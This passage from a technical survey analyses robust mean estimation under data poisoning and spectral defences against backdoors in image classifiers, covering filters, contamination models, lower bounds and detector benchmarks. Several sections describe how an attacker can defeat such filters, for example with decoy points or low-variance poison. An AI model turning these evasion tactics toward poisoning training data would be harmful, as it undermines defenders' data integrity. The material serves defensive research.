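Along the line joining the two means, stability keeps the first part close to 1 and the second cannot be negative. The third must therefore be small, which bounds the gap between the means. The overall mean is $\mu_A + \varepsilon(\mu_E - \mu_A)$, so

$$\|\mu_{S'}-\mu\| \le O\big(\delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}\big),$$

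where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. With unlimited data, 5% poison and a top eigenvalue of exactly 1, the gap is at most 2.42. The poison then contributes at most 0.12 to the error and the deletions at most 0.11. A defender who sees perfectly normal variance in every direction therefore knows that the mean is off by no more than 0.23, without knowing anything about the poison.

### The filter, step by step

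If the top eigenvalue is too large, the defender has to change the data. The version of the filter that needs only stability works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current data, the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector $v$.
2. If the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ, stop and return the mean. Here λ is a fixed multiple of δ²/ε.
3. Otherwise, give each point a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along $v$. Keep the scores of the εn highest-scoring points and set the others to zero.
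4. Remove each point with probability equal to its score divided by the largest score.
5. Go back to step 1 with the remaining points.

The procedure always removes the highest-scoring point, so it must end. Many versions begin by deleting extremely distant points. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* suggests a cutoff of $10\sqrt{d}$ from the coordinate-wise median, which is 226 in the running example.

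Step 4 removes at least as much poison as clean data on average. Before step 3 sets any scores to zero, the scores of all the points add up to n times the variance along $v$, which is more than n(1 + λ). Stability keeps the clean points' total close to n, so the poison accounts for most of the excess, at least two thirds of λn. Stability also keeps the clean total near its Gaussian value both with and without the εn highest-scoring clean points, so those points contribute at most about 2nδ²/ε. If λ is at least 8δ²/ε, the clean points have at most half of the total score left after step 3. Since the probability of removing a point is proportional to its score, clean points make up at most half of the expected removals.

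This holds only on average, so a run of bad luck could still remove too much clean data. To bound that risk, Diakonikolas and Kane track the number of points by which the current dataset differs from the clean sample. This number starts at no more than 2εn, which is 500 in the running example (250 clean points deleted and 250 poisoned points added). It cannot be negative and does not increase on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds three times its starting value is at most one third. Removing points independently makes the failure probability exponentially small in εn.

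The constants in this proof are loose. The clean sample has to remain stable after losing 3 × 500 = 1,500 points, or 30% of its points. The theorem is meant for small ε, and even 5% is rather large for it.

The filter does much better than this on Gaussian poison with a shift of 6.4. If $v$ points along Δ, about 248 of the 250 highest-scoring points are poisoned. The first round removes around 120 of these poisoned points and probably no clean ones.

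The 2016 filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses a deterministic cut. It searches for a distance $t$ beyond which the fraction of points exceeds $8e^{-t^2/2}$ plus a small correction, after allowing for error in the mean. Clean data have far fewer points beyond that distance, so most of the points removed must be poison. For the same shift of 6.4, with a failure probability of 1%, this rule allows a cut about 4.2 from the sample mean, which removes roughly 240 poisoned points in a single round.

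Repeating the filter matters because an attacker can use decoy points to control the top eigenvector. Lai and colleagues describe placing a tenth of the poison far out on both sides along one direction and the rest closer in, on one side, along another. In the running example, 25 points at ±22.6 along the first direction raise the variance there to about 3.5 and barely move the mean. The other 225 points are at a distance of 6 along the second direction, where they move the mean by 0.27 but raise the variance to only about 2.5. The top eigenvector then points along the first direction and misses the shift in the mean. A filter removes the decoys first and finds the second direction in a later round.

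An attacker can also slow the filter by spreading poison over many directions, so that each round removes only a few points. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) addresses this for the related problem of finding the direction in which the clean data varies most. Its method filters along a random combination of the leading eigenvectors, so an attacker can't easily hide a point by placing it at right angles to one of them.

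### How accurate the estimate is

For Gaussian clean data with known covariance, the filter achieves an error of $O(\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)})$ under strong contamination, with a sample size of order $d/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. Under Huber contamination, an efficient algorithm can achieve an error of $O(\varepsilon)$.

The extra factor comes from the tails of the clean data. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) explain that a filter must tolerate a variance of about $1 + \varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because filtering further might delete too many clean points in the tails. The remaining poison can then sit about $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ from the centre. The improved algorithm checks about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ directions together. A clean point is unlikely to lie far out in many of them at once, so the filter can use a stricter threshold. When only a few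 suspicious directions remain, the algorithm searches them exhaustively. For 5% poison the extra factor is only 1.7, smaller than many of the constants that $O(\cdot)$ hides.

With unlimited computing time, $O(\varepsilon)$ is possible under strong contamination too, although there is evidence that efficient algorithms cannot reach it.

Weaker assumptions about the clean data lead to larger errors. The table gives Diakonikolas and Kane's error rates under strong contamination, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the sample size. Each rate is the best possible for its assumption, up to a constant.

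| Assumption about the clean data | Error | At ε = 0.05 | Sample size | With d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails no heavier than Gaussian, covariance $I$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | 0.087 | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 205,000 |
| Bounded fourth moments, covariance $I$ | $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.11 | $d/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ | 46,000 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.22 | $d/\varepsilon$ | 10,000 |

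The required sample size decreases down the table only because the target gets easier. For image features, assuming that the covariance is known is a substantial assumption. If the clean data are Gaussian with unknown covariance, the 2016 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues estimates the covariance first, which raises the required sample size to order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, about 105 million points for the running example.

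### A limit for every estimator

No estimator can do better than an error proportional to ε, even with unlimited data and computing time. The proof needs only one dimension. Let $p$ be the density of $N(0,1)$ and $q$ the density of $N(m,1)$, and consider the density

$$z = (1-\varepsilon)\max(p,q).$$

$z$ is greater than $(1-\varepsilon)p$ where $q$ exceeds $p$ and equal to it elsewhere, so $z$ is a mixture of $p$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some poison with probability $\varepsilon$. By the same argument, it is also a mixture of $q$ with different poison. The attacker adds points to the right of $m/2$, where $q$ is larger, if the clean data come from $p$, and to the left if they come from $q$. Both attacks produce the same distribution, so we cannot tell whether the true mean is 0 or $m$, however much data we have. Any estimate must be wrong by at least $m/2$ in one of the two cases.

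The densities determine how large $m$ can be. For $z$ to integrate to 1, the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ has to equal ε/(1−ε). For two Gaussians this distance is $2\Phi(m/2)-1$, which gives

$$\frac{m}{2} = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

At ε = 0.05 this is 0.066. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error under Huber contamination. The median has this error when all the poison is on one side, so it achieves the limit in one dimension. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) divides Huber's approach into minimising the worst-case bias and minimising the worst-case variance.

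If the true mean is 0, the poisoned points in this construction lie on average 1.32 standard deviations to the right, well inside the clean data, and raise the variance by only about 5%. But the attacker has to choose the distribution of these points carefully. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limit to the attacker's freedom to choose any distribution for the poison.

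Attackers who can also delete clean points do more damage. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that these attackers can make two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most 2ε. For Gaussians at ε = 0.05, this raises the unavoidable error from 0.066 to 0.126.

### What 5,000 points can support

The running example has far fewer points than the theorem requires. Even without poison, the mean of 5,000 clean points in 512 dimensions is typically off by $\sqrt{d/n} = 0.32$, almost five times the 0.066 limit. To reduce this sampling error to ε = 0.05, the defender needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ = 204,800 points, about four times the CIFAR-10 training set. Canonne and colleagues note that the sample size needed for a given error is of the same order whether or not the attacker sees the clean data.

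With fewer points the argument still applies, but δ is larger. The clean sample's mean is off by 0.32, and an attacker can increase this to about 0.43 by deleting the 5% of points whose removal increases the error most. So δ is at least 0.43 and δ²/ε is at least 3.7, which puts the theorem's stopping threshold for the top eigenvalue at 4.7 or more. With a shift of 6.4 the top eigenvalue is 3.10, so a filter using this threshold stops immediately and leaves all 250 poisoned points in the data. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the poison and the sampling error each contribute 0.32 in roughly perpendicular directions, and the total error of about 0.45 is within a small constant factor of δ.

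A practical defender would set the stopping threshold just above 1.74, the top eigenvalue of pure noise at this size, so the filter would react to an eigenvalue of 3.10. This threshold is sensible if the clean data are close to Gaussian, but the proof that the filter removes more poison than clean data no longer applies.

The two errors also differ in how they are spread across directions. The sampling error of 0.32 is spread over 512 directions and amounts to only about 0.014 in any direction fixed beforehand, while the poison puts all of its 0.32 into one direction of the attacker's choice. The two errors matter equally to a defender who only needs the overall distance to be small, but a defender who cares about the attacker's direction faces an error from the poison more than twenty times as large as the sampling error.

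### Poison that the filter leaves behind

The theorem guarantees an accurate estimate of the mean, but even a successful run of the filter can leave much of the poison in the data. Suppose the filter in the running example stops when the top eigenvalue falls to the noise level. With a shift of 6.4, this happens when about 38 poisoned points remain, if they still have roughly their original distribution. Those points move the mean by only 0.05, so the estimate is still accurate, but a model trained on the filtered data is still trained on all of them.

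The filter can remove clean points as well as poisoned ones, so removal is not reliable evidence of poisoning. Some clean points in the tails will look just like poison along $v$, and the proof still holds if the filter discards them, provided that the totals stay in balance.

No algorithm can identify the poisoned points in general. In the construction with two Gaussians, the poison lies on the right if the true mean is 0 and on the left if it is $m$, but the data have the same distribution in both cases, so any rule for flagging points would flag the same ones.

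## The view in between: shifted outliers placed by an adversary

The construction with two Gaussians needs poison whose density is exactly zero on one side of $m/2$. Mean-shift contamination rules this out. The attacker can choose any centre $z_i$ for each of the n points, and the point then comes from $N(\mu, I)$ with probability 1−ε and from $N(z_i, I)$ with probability ε. Every outlier has the same Gaussian noise around its centre as a clean point has around μ, so the poison's density is never zero.

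Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, compare the one-dimensional version with Huber's model:

$$\text{Huber:}\quad (1-\varepsilon)\,N(\mu,1)+\varepsilon\,Q \qquad\qquad \text{mean-shift:}\quad (1-\varepsilon)\,N(\mu,1)+\varepsilon\,\big(Q * N(0,1)\big)$$

Here $Q * N(0,1)$ is the distribution of a centre drawn from $Q$ plus independent Gaussian noise. In both models the attacker can choose any $Q$. The Gaussian poison of the average-case model is the special case in which $Q$ puts all its weight on one point, μ + Δ. The attacker can also split the poison into groups or give each point its own centre. A guarantee must cover all of these choices, but only for typical draws of the noise, because the attacker fixes the centres before the noise is drawn.

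### Removing the noise

With enough data, the defender in this model can estimate the true mean to any accuracy, a property called consistency. This is impossible under Huber contamination, where the worst-case error with 5% poison cannot fall below 0.066.

The difference comes from the characteristic function, which is the average of $e^{i\omega x}$ over the data, taken at every frequency ω. Under mean-shift contamination it factorises:

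$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{i\omega x}\big] = e^{-\omega^2/2}\,\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{i\omega\mu}+\varepsilon\,q(\omega)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the characteristic function of $Q$ and never exceeds 1 in size. The factor $e^{-\omega^2/2}$ comes from the noise. It is the same for clean and poisoned points, and the defender knows it, so the defender can divide it out. This step is called deconvolution, and it leaves the characteristic function of the centres alone. At least 95% of the centres are at the single point μ, however close to it the attacker puts the rest.

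Kotekal and Gao prove that no other value of the mean fits the data if ε is below one half. If a wrong candidate $m$ were the true mean, the expression in square brackets would stay within ε of $(1-\varepsilon)e^{i\omega m}$ at every frequency. But at ω = π/(m−μ), $e^{i\omega\mu}$ and $e^{i\omega m}$ point in opposite directions, so the clean parts for the two means are 2(1−ε) apart. Poison can account for at most ε under each hypothesis, or 2ε in total. This leaves a gap of at least 2(1−2ε), which is 1.8 for 5% poison. The gap can close only at ε = ½, when the attacker can build an exact copy of the clean cloud somewhere else.

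In a finite sample, the average of $e^{i\omega x}$ is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and dividing by $e^{-\omega^2/2}$ magnifies this error. With 5,000 points, the error is 0.014 before the division. After the division, the error is 0.10 at ω = 2 and 1.27 at ω = 3, which is larger than the clean signal of 0.95. The defender needs high frequencies to rule out candidates close to μ, so each gain in accuracy requires much more data than the last.

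Kotekal and Gao work out the best possible error in one dimension. Up to about $\sqrt{n}$ poisoned points, or 71 of 5,000, do no more harm than sampling error. Beyond that, and up to a quarter of the data, the error is of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\log(e\,\varepsilon^2 n)}},$$

compared with ε in Huber's model. Ignoring constants, 5% poison gives an error of 0.027 with 5,000 points and 0.015 with five million. A thousand times as much data does not even halve the error, though it would reduce ordinary sampling error by a factor of 32.

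### An efficient algorithm in many dimensions

In principle, the defender could apply the one-dimensional method along a fine grid of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. In 2025 Diakonikolas and colleagues found the first efficient algorithm for many dimensions. It starts with a rough estimate of the mean from a worst-case method and subtracts it from every point. Let $u$ be the error of this rough estimate, and measure all centres $z$ from it. Then

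$$\mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top - I\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[zz^\top\big] \succeq (1-\varepsilon)\,uu^\top ,$$

where ⪰ means that the left side is at least as large in every direction. Subtracting $I$ removes the noise, and the poison can only add to what remains. If the matrix is small along some direction, $u$ must be small there too, and the defender can keep the rough estimate. The search for $u$ can then be limited to the eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues.

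An attacker can defeat this simple version by putting centres far out in many directions, which creates many large eigenvalues. The algorithm therefore gives each point the weight $e^{-\gamma(\|x\|^2-d)}$, which falls quickly with distance. On average, a point with centre $z$ now contributes roughly $zz^\top e^{-\gamma\|z\|^2}$. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to at most about 1/γ, however far out $z$ is. For a target accuracy τ, this leaves at most about 1/(γτ²) directions to search.

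A larger γ leaves fewer directions, but it makes the weights of ordinary points more uneven, and the required sample size grows like $e^{d\gamma^2}$. The algorithm first sets γ to about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which reduces d dimensions to about $\sqrt{d}/\tau^2$. When that stops helping, it switches to $1/(\tau\sqrt{d})$, which gives about $\sqrt{d}/\tau$. It then repeats the reduction with fresh data in the smaller space. For τ = 0.2, and ignoring constants, the first setting does not reduce 512 dimensions, but repeating the second reduces them to 113, then 53, then 36. The reduction levels off near 1/τ² = 25 dimensions, where an exhaustive search over directions is feasible.

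The filter cannot replace this procedure, because the poisoned points it leaves behind can still cause an error of order ε, even if they all have Gaussian noise.

### What accuracy costs

The algorithm tolerates any poison fraction up to 0.49 without being told what it is, and succeeds with probability 99%. It needs about

$$\frac{d}{\tau^2} + 2^{O(1/\tau^2)}$$

points, ignoring logarithmic factors and a slightly higher power of 1/τ in the first term. With d = 512 and the hidden constant set to 1, the costs at two accuracies are:

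- **τ = 0.5:** the first term is 2,048 and the exponential term is $2^4 = 16$, which is negligible.
- **τ = 0.2:** the first term is 12,800 and the exponential term is $2^{25}$, or about 34 million.

These figures depend heavily on the constant. If it were 2, the 34 million would become about $10^{15}$. When nearly half the data is poisoned, no method can avoid an exponential term of this kind, even in one dimension.

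With little poison, the defender needs far fewer samples. It is enough to find a frequency at which the two hypotheses differ by more than the 2ε that poison can account for. For a candidate that is wrong by τ, this happens at ω ≈ 2ε/τ rather than at π/τ, where the hypotheses point in opposite directions. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) accordingly gives a sample size of about $d\,e^{O((\varepsilon/\tau)^2)}$. The table shows the exponential factor with its constant set to 1, next to the Huber limit for the same poison fraction.

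| Poison fraction | Huber limit | Factor at τ = 0.2 | Factor at τ = 0.05 | Factor at τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.066 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 520 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.3 | 55 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 30% | 0.57 | 9.5 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁹⁷ |

The mean-shift assumption therefore helps most when much of the data is poisoned and the defender wants moderate accuracy. With 30% poison, an error of 0.2 is impossible under Huber contamination but achievable with fairly little data under the mean-shift assumption. With 5% poison, the assumption only matters for errors below about 0.066, and in 512 dimensions sampling error alone exceeds that until the defender has about 117,500 points. The 2026 method searches exponentially many directions, so its analysis establishes how much data is enough but doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

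### Noise that is not Gaussian

The sample size is exponential because the Gaussian's characteristic function is so small at high frequencies, falling to 0.000004 at ω = 5. Laplace noise has a sharp peak and heavier tails, and with the same variance its characteristic function is $2/(2+\omega^2)$, which is still 0.07 at that frequency, so dividing by it amplifies sampling error far less. Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, give an algorithm for Laplace noise based on this difference. Its sample size and running time are polynomial in d and 1/τ if the poison fraction is below some fixed constant. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, their method needs about $2^{O(d/\tau^2)}$ points, far more than the 2025 algorithm.

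The 2026 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives a criterion for general noise. For every candidate mean at least τ from the true mean, there must be a frequency at which the noise's characteristic function is not too small and the two means give clearly different phases. If the function has magnitude at least δ at these frequencies, about d/δ² points are enough, and any method needs at least some power of 1/δ. For Laplace noise, about $d\varepsilon^2/\tau^4$ points are enough.

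Noise with density proportional to $(\sin(\pi x)/(\pi x))^2$ fails the test because its characteristic function is exactly zero above a certain frequency. The data then contain no information at the frequencies needed to distinguish nearby means, so consistent estimation is impossible even though clean and poisoned points share the same noise distribution and the attacker has no control over the noise.

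The defender must also know the noise distribution or learn it. In one dimension, Kotekal and Gao estimate an unknown Gaussian variance from the contaminated data. In many dimensions, Diakonikolas and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for unknown covariance as an open problem, which is a serious gap for image features.

### Other restrictions that help

The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" because it rules out consistency for any constant ε, and notes that natural conditions on the poison lead to better guarantees. Limiting which part of the data the attacker can change also improves the guarantees. In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026), the attacker can corrupt the responses in a regression but not the inputs, much like a poisoner who can only change labels. The best possible error is then strictly smaller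 than under Huber contamination.

*High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can hide points but not alter them. The attacker can hide at most a fraction ε of the clean density at any location, so it cannot cut off a whole tail. Even a small change in a Gaussian's mean changes the density far out in the tail by a large factor, which hiding an ε fraction cannot disguise. Consistent estimation is therefore possible, but it may be impractical. For τ = 0.5 and d = 512, ignoring constants, about $d\,e^{1/\tau^2}$ = 28,000 points contain enough information, but the evidence suggests that efficient algorithms need about $d^{1/\tau^2}$, or 69 billion. Mean-shift contamination has no comparable gap when the poison fraction is a large constant, because the 2025 algorithm is efficient and needs close to the fewest samples possible.

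### Can a poisoner control the noise?

The mean-shift model comes partly from large-scale hypothesis testing, for example in genetics. The outliers there are real effects that nobody chooses, so it is natural to assume that every measurement has the same noise. In poisoning, this assumption needs justification, because an attacker might be able to reduce the noise. *Robust Mean Estimation Against Oblivious Adversaries* (Li, 2023) describes an adversary who corrupts the samples before the noise is added. This would fit an attacker who puts stickers on road signs that other people then photograph, since the attacker doesn't control the weather, the angle or the camera. An attacker who uploads image files can set every pixel, so the description does not fit that case.

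The backdoor of Tran and colleagues is an intermediate case. The poisoned images are real photographs of planes, so their features vary naturally, but they vary as planes do, not as birds do. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the defender can treat extra noise in the poison as randomness in the centres, so it would be harmless. This requires the poison to be at least as variable as the clean data in every direction, and nothing guarantees this for planes among birds. An attacker who knows the defence can also break the condition by using near-identical photographs.

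If the clean noise has variance 1 and the poison's noise has variance 1−s, dividing out the clean noise multiplies the poison's term by $e^{s\omega^2/2}$. If the poison has no noise, this factor is about 90 at ω = 3. The poison's contribution can then reach 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, far above the clean signal of 0.95, and the uniqueness proof fails. The matrix method also fails, because subtracting $I$ removes more noise than the poison has and leaves a negative term that can cancel the contribution from $u$.

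No algorithm can restore consistency. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that adding Gaussian noise of the same variance to every point of a Huber-contaminated dataset turns it into a mean-shift dataset whose outliers have too little noise. A consistent estimator for such data would therefore achieve a smaller error than Huber's limit allows. Rescaling their argument shows that with 5% poison, no estimator can guarantee an error below $0.066\sqrt{s}$, where s is the variance of the clean data minus that of the poison. This bound is 0.021 if the poison has 10% less variance than the clean data. Adding noise to the whole training set does not help the defender, because it raises both variances equally and leaves s unchanged.

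## What spectral backdoor filters assume, and why they are read as worst-case defences

Mean-shift contamination only helps a defender who knows how the clean features vary, and nobody knows this for the features of real photographs. In 2018 Tran and colleagues proposed Spectral Signatures, a filter that requires much less knowledge. Its central step, looking along the top eigenvector, comes from the worst-case algorithms of 2016. The lemma behind the filter needs only a limit on how widely the clean and poisoned features spread. In exchange, it assumes that the poison lies far from the clean data, but a worst-case attacker doesn't have to put it there.

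### The algorithm and its lemma

The defender takes five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. For each class, compute the feature vector of every image and subtract the class average.
3. Find the top eigenvector $v$ of the covariance, and score each image by its squared distance from the average along $v$.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
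5. Retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

In the running example, the defender removes 375 images from the class. The algorithm does not test whether a class contains poison, so on a dataset with ten such classes it removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. The worst-case filter instead stops when no direction has unusual variance.

The lemma concerns any two distributions, one clean and one poisoned, whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. Let Δ be the difference between their means and let ε be less than one half. The lemma requires

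$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Then, for some distance $t$ from the overall mean, measured along $v$, less than a fraction ε of the clean points lie beyond $t$ and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned points lie within it. In the running example, the required shift has length $\sqrt{120}$, or about 11.

The first step of the proof shows that $v$ points roughly along Δ. The variance along Δ is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$, and the variance along $v$ must be at least as large, because $v$ is the direction of highest variance. But the variance along $v$ is also at most $\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2$. Together these give

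$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \;\ge\; \|\Delta\|^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With a shift of 11, the two means are therefore at least 9.9 apart along $v$. The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality. In any distribution with variance σ², at most a fraction σ²/s² lies more than $s$ from the mean, and this bound is 5% when $s$ is 4.5. A cut 5.0 from the overall mean, about halfway between the two groups, then leaves at most 5% of each group on the wrong side.

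The lemma requires a shift four times as long as the 2.6 at which the largest eigenvalue first stands out from noise. Part of the difference arises because the lemma is about identifying individual points, and at 2.6 the two groups still overlap heavily. Most of it arises because the lemma allows distributions of any shape. Chebyshev's inequality has to hold even for a clean class in which 5% of the images sit 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, whereas only about 0.0008% of Gaussian points lie that far out. For two round Gaussian clouds and unlimited data, a cut with the same error rates exists once the shift reaches about 3.8.

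The guarantee is also weaker than Tran and colleagues suggest when they write that removing the top ε fraction of points is "essentially guaranteed" to remove all the poison. In the running example, the lemma allows 237 clean points beyond the cut and 12 poisoned points within it. If those clean points happen to have the highest scores, removing 375 points removes only 138 poisoned ones. The lemma also assumes unlimited data. The version for finite samples raises the constant from 6 to 10, which means a shift of 14, and needs a sample size of order $(d\log n)/\varepsilon$. With the hidden constant set to 1, this is about 87,000 points, while the running example has 5,000.

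### The filter worked where the lemma did not apply

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, using features from one of its last layers, and report results for a selection of eight attacks. With 250 poisoned images, one pass of the filter left between 0 and 57 of them in the data, and with 500 it left at most 7. After retraining, the network assigned triggered images to the attacker's class at a rate within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. This held for all the reported attacks, including the one with 57 poisoned images remaining, whose success rate fell from 74% to 2%.

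Their published measurements can be used to check the lemma's condition roughly. When they labelled planes as birds, the class mean moved by 6.2. If they used 500 poisoned images among 5,500, as in the paper's plots, the means of the clean and poisoned groups were 11 times as far apart, or about 68. The largest singular value of the clean birds, 1,194, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17. At this poison fraction, the lemma requires a gap of 8.1 standard deviations, or 137, which is about twice the estimated gap. For cars labelled as cats, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, and the means were about 81 apart, where the lemma requires 117.

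So the lemma covers neither example, although the filter removed nearly all the poison in attacks of both kinds. The two are consistent because the lemma gives a sufficient condition with loose constants, and Tran and colleagues offer it as intuition. The success on CIFAR-10 is therefore an experimental finding about certain attacks and networks, and the lemma doesn't guarantee the same result for others.

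"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" states that its method "crucially relies" on the features of poisoned images differing from those of clean images far more than clean images' features differ from one another. The paper tests this by merging cats and dogs into a more varied class, "pets". The filter still removed every poisoned car labelled as a pet.

### Between the two views

The lemma allows the poison any shape within its variance limit, as a worst-case theorem would, but it also assumes a common shift, as the average-case model does, and requires that shift to be large. In the running example, the lemma does not cover Gaussian poison with a shift of 6.4, although the algorithm would catch nearly all of it. It also does not cover two groups of 125, each 10 away on opposite sides of the clean mean, although the algorithm would remove them. Many attacks outside the lemma are therefore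 easy to catch, but the lemma gives no way to tell which ones.

The learned features create a second gap. The worst-case proofs assume that the points the attacker doesn't touch stay fixed. With Spectral Signatures, the network that computes the features has trained on the poison, so an attacker who adds 250 images changes the feature vectors of all the clean images. The defence then has to assume that the clean features stay stable in every network that some poison could produce. Tran and colleagues have a good reason to accept this, because training tends to amplify the trigger, but the defender can't enforce that tendency. An attacker who knows the defence can violate separability, as Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*.

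Tran and colleagues also tried defences from robust stochastic optimisation, which have stronger worst-case guarantees. These defences apply the 2016 tools to training itself and aim to protect overall accuracy, but they were "unable to reliably detect the corrupted data points". A backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so a method can protect accuracy and still miss the poisoned data.

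### SPECTRE: rescaling by the clean covariance

Spectral Signatures scores points along the wrong direction if the clean features vary much more along some directions than along others. Suppose the clean points in the running example have variance 9 along one direction perpendicular to Δ. Poison with a shift of 6.4 raises the variance along Δ only to 2.95, so the top eigenvector lies along that perpendicular direction. Removing the 375 highest-scoring points would then catch about 19 of the 250 poisoned ones, no more than removing 375 points at random.

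Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this often happens with real features, and proposed rescaling the data first, a step called whitening. If Σ is the covariance of the clean points, multiplying every point by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives the clean points variance 1 in every direction, and the poison stands out again. It would not stand out if the defender used the covariance of the whole dataset, because that would shrink the poison's direction too. The defender therefore needs to estimate the covariance of the clean points without knowing which points are clean, and worst-case theory provides estimators for this problem.

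SPECTRE first projects the features onto their leading $k$ directions, with $k$ up to about 100. It then estimates the clean mean and covariance robustly, whitens the data and gives each whitened point $\tilde h_i$ the score

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}Q},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened points and $\|\tilde\Sigma\|$ its largest eigenvalue. At α = 0 the score is proportional to the squared distance from the centre. As α grows, it approaches the squared distance along the top eigenvector alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives weight to several high-variance directions at once. This helps when the poison carries several different triggers. Like Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned points, but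 only from the class that it identifies as the target.

SPECTRE performed much better than Spectral Signatures when Hayase and colleagues used a one-pixel trigger to make a network classify trucks as deer. With 125 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. Spectral Signatures raised that rate to 83%, because it removed clean images and left the poison, while SPECTRE reduced it to zero. With 250 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures reduced the success rate only from 89% to 88%, a much worse result than Tran and colleagues had reported for the same number. Its performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the trigger, the classes and the training run.

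Another experiment tests how much robust estimation contributes. SPECTRE caught none of the same 125 images without whitening, 51 when whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when whitening with the robust covariance. Across the 18 attacks in that comparison, which included images that looked correctly labelled, the full method removed at least 98% of the poison.

The theorem that Hayase and colleagues cite for the robust estimator is a worst-case result: it holds for any corruption of an ε fraction of the points, provided that the clean data are Gaussian and the sample size is of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, this is about 6.7 billion points for their 4,096-dimensional features and 5% poison, but each class has only 5,000. They project the features to fewer dimensions first because, as they acknowledge, "we do not have enough samples to do robust estimation". Even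 after projection to $k$ = 20 dimensions, the theorem requires 160,000 points. It also guarantees only an accurate covariance estimate, not that the poison will then stand out.

A later paper, *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, proves a theorem about detection that it calls the "first theoretical justification" of defences based on robust covariance. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. The theorem assumes that the clean and poisoned features come from two Gaussian distributions whose means are far apart compared with the poison's spread. If there is enough data and the poisoned fraction ε is small enough, filtering reduces that fraction to a chosen power of ε. With ε², for example, 5% would become 0.25%. The proof uses the accuracy of the robust covariance to show that, after whitening, the top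 eigenvector points towards the poison.

The theorem therefore justifies SPECTRE in the average-case model, although one of SPECTRE's components is a worst-case estimator. In the same paper's experiments on handwritten characters, a little poison slipped past every existing defence tested, including SPECTRE, in each round of training, so the attack's success rate eventually approached 100% when training continued over many rounds.

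### Results on current benchmarks

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared 13 detectors on CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, using a PreActResNet18 network. They made each of ten attacks strong enough to succeed more than 90% of the time, but did not give a poison rate for this comparison. Spectral Signatures caught 12.1% to 93.1% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 4.2% to 20.1% of the clean ones. The table shows six of the ten attacks.

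| Attack | How it marks the images | Poison caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch, wrong label | 93.1% | 5.6% |
| Blend | Faint overlay of another picture, wrong label | 91.8% | 4.9% |
| SIG | Wave pattern, correct label | 61.0% | 20.1% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 59.6% | 8.8% |
| ISSBA | Invisible pattern that differs between images | 45.5% | 4.2% |
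| Narcissus | Optimised pattern, correct label | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The filter is best at detecting the attacks closest to the average-case model, in which every poisoned image carries the same pattern and comes from a class other than the one on its label. SIG also uses one pattern, but its images keep their correct labels, so the shift doesn't include the difference between classes. This may explain why the filter misses more of them. False alarms are a problem even in the best case, since 5.6% of CIFAR-10 is about 2,800 clean images.

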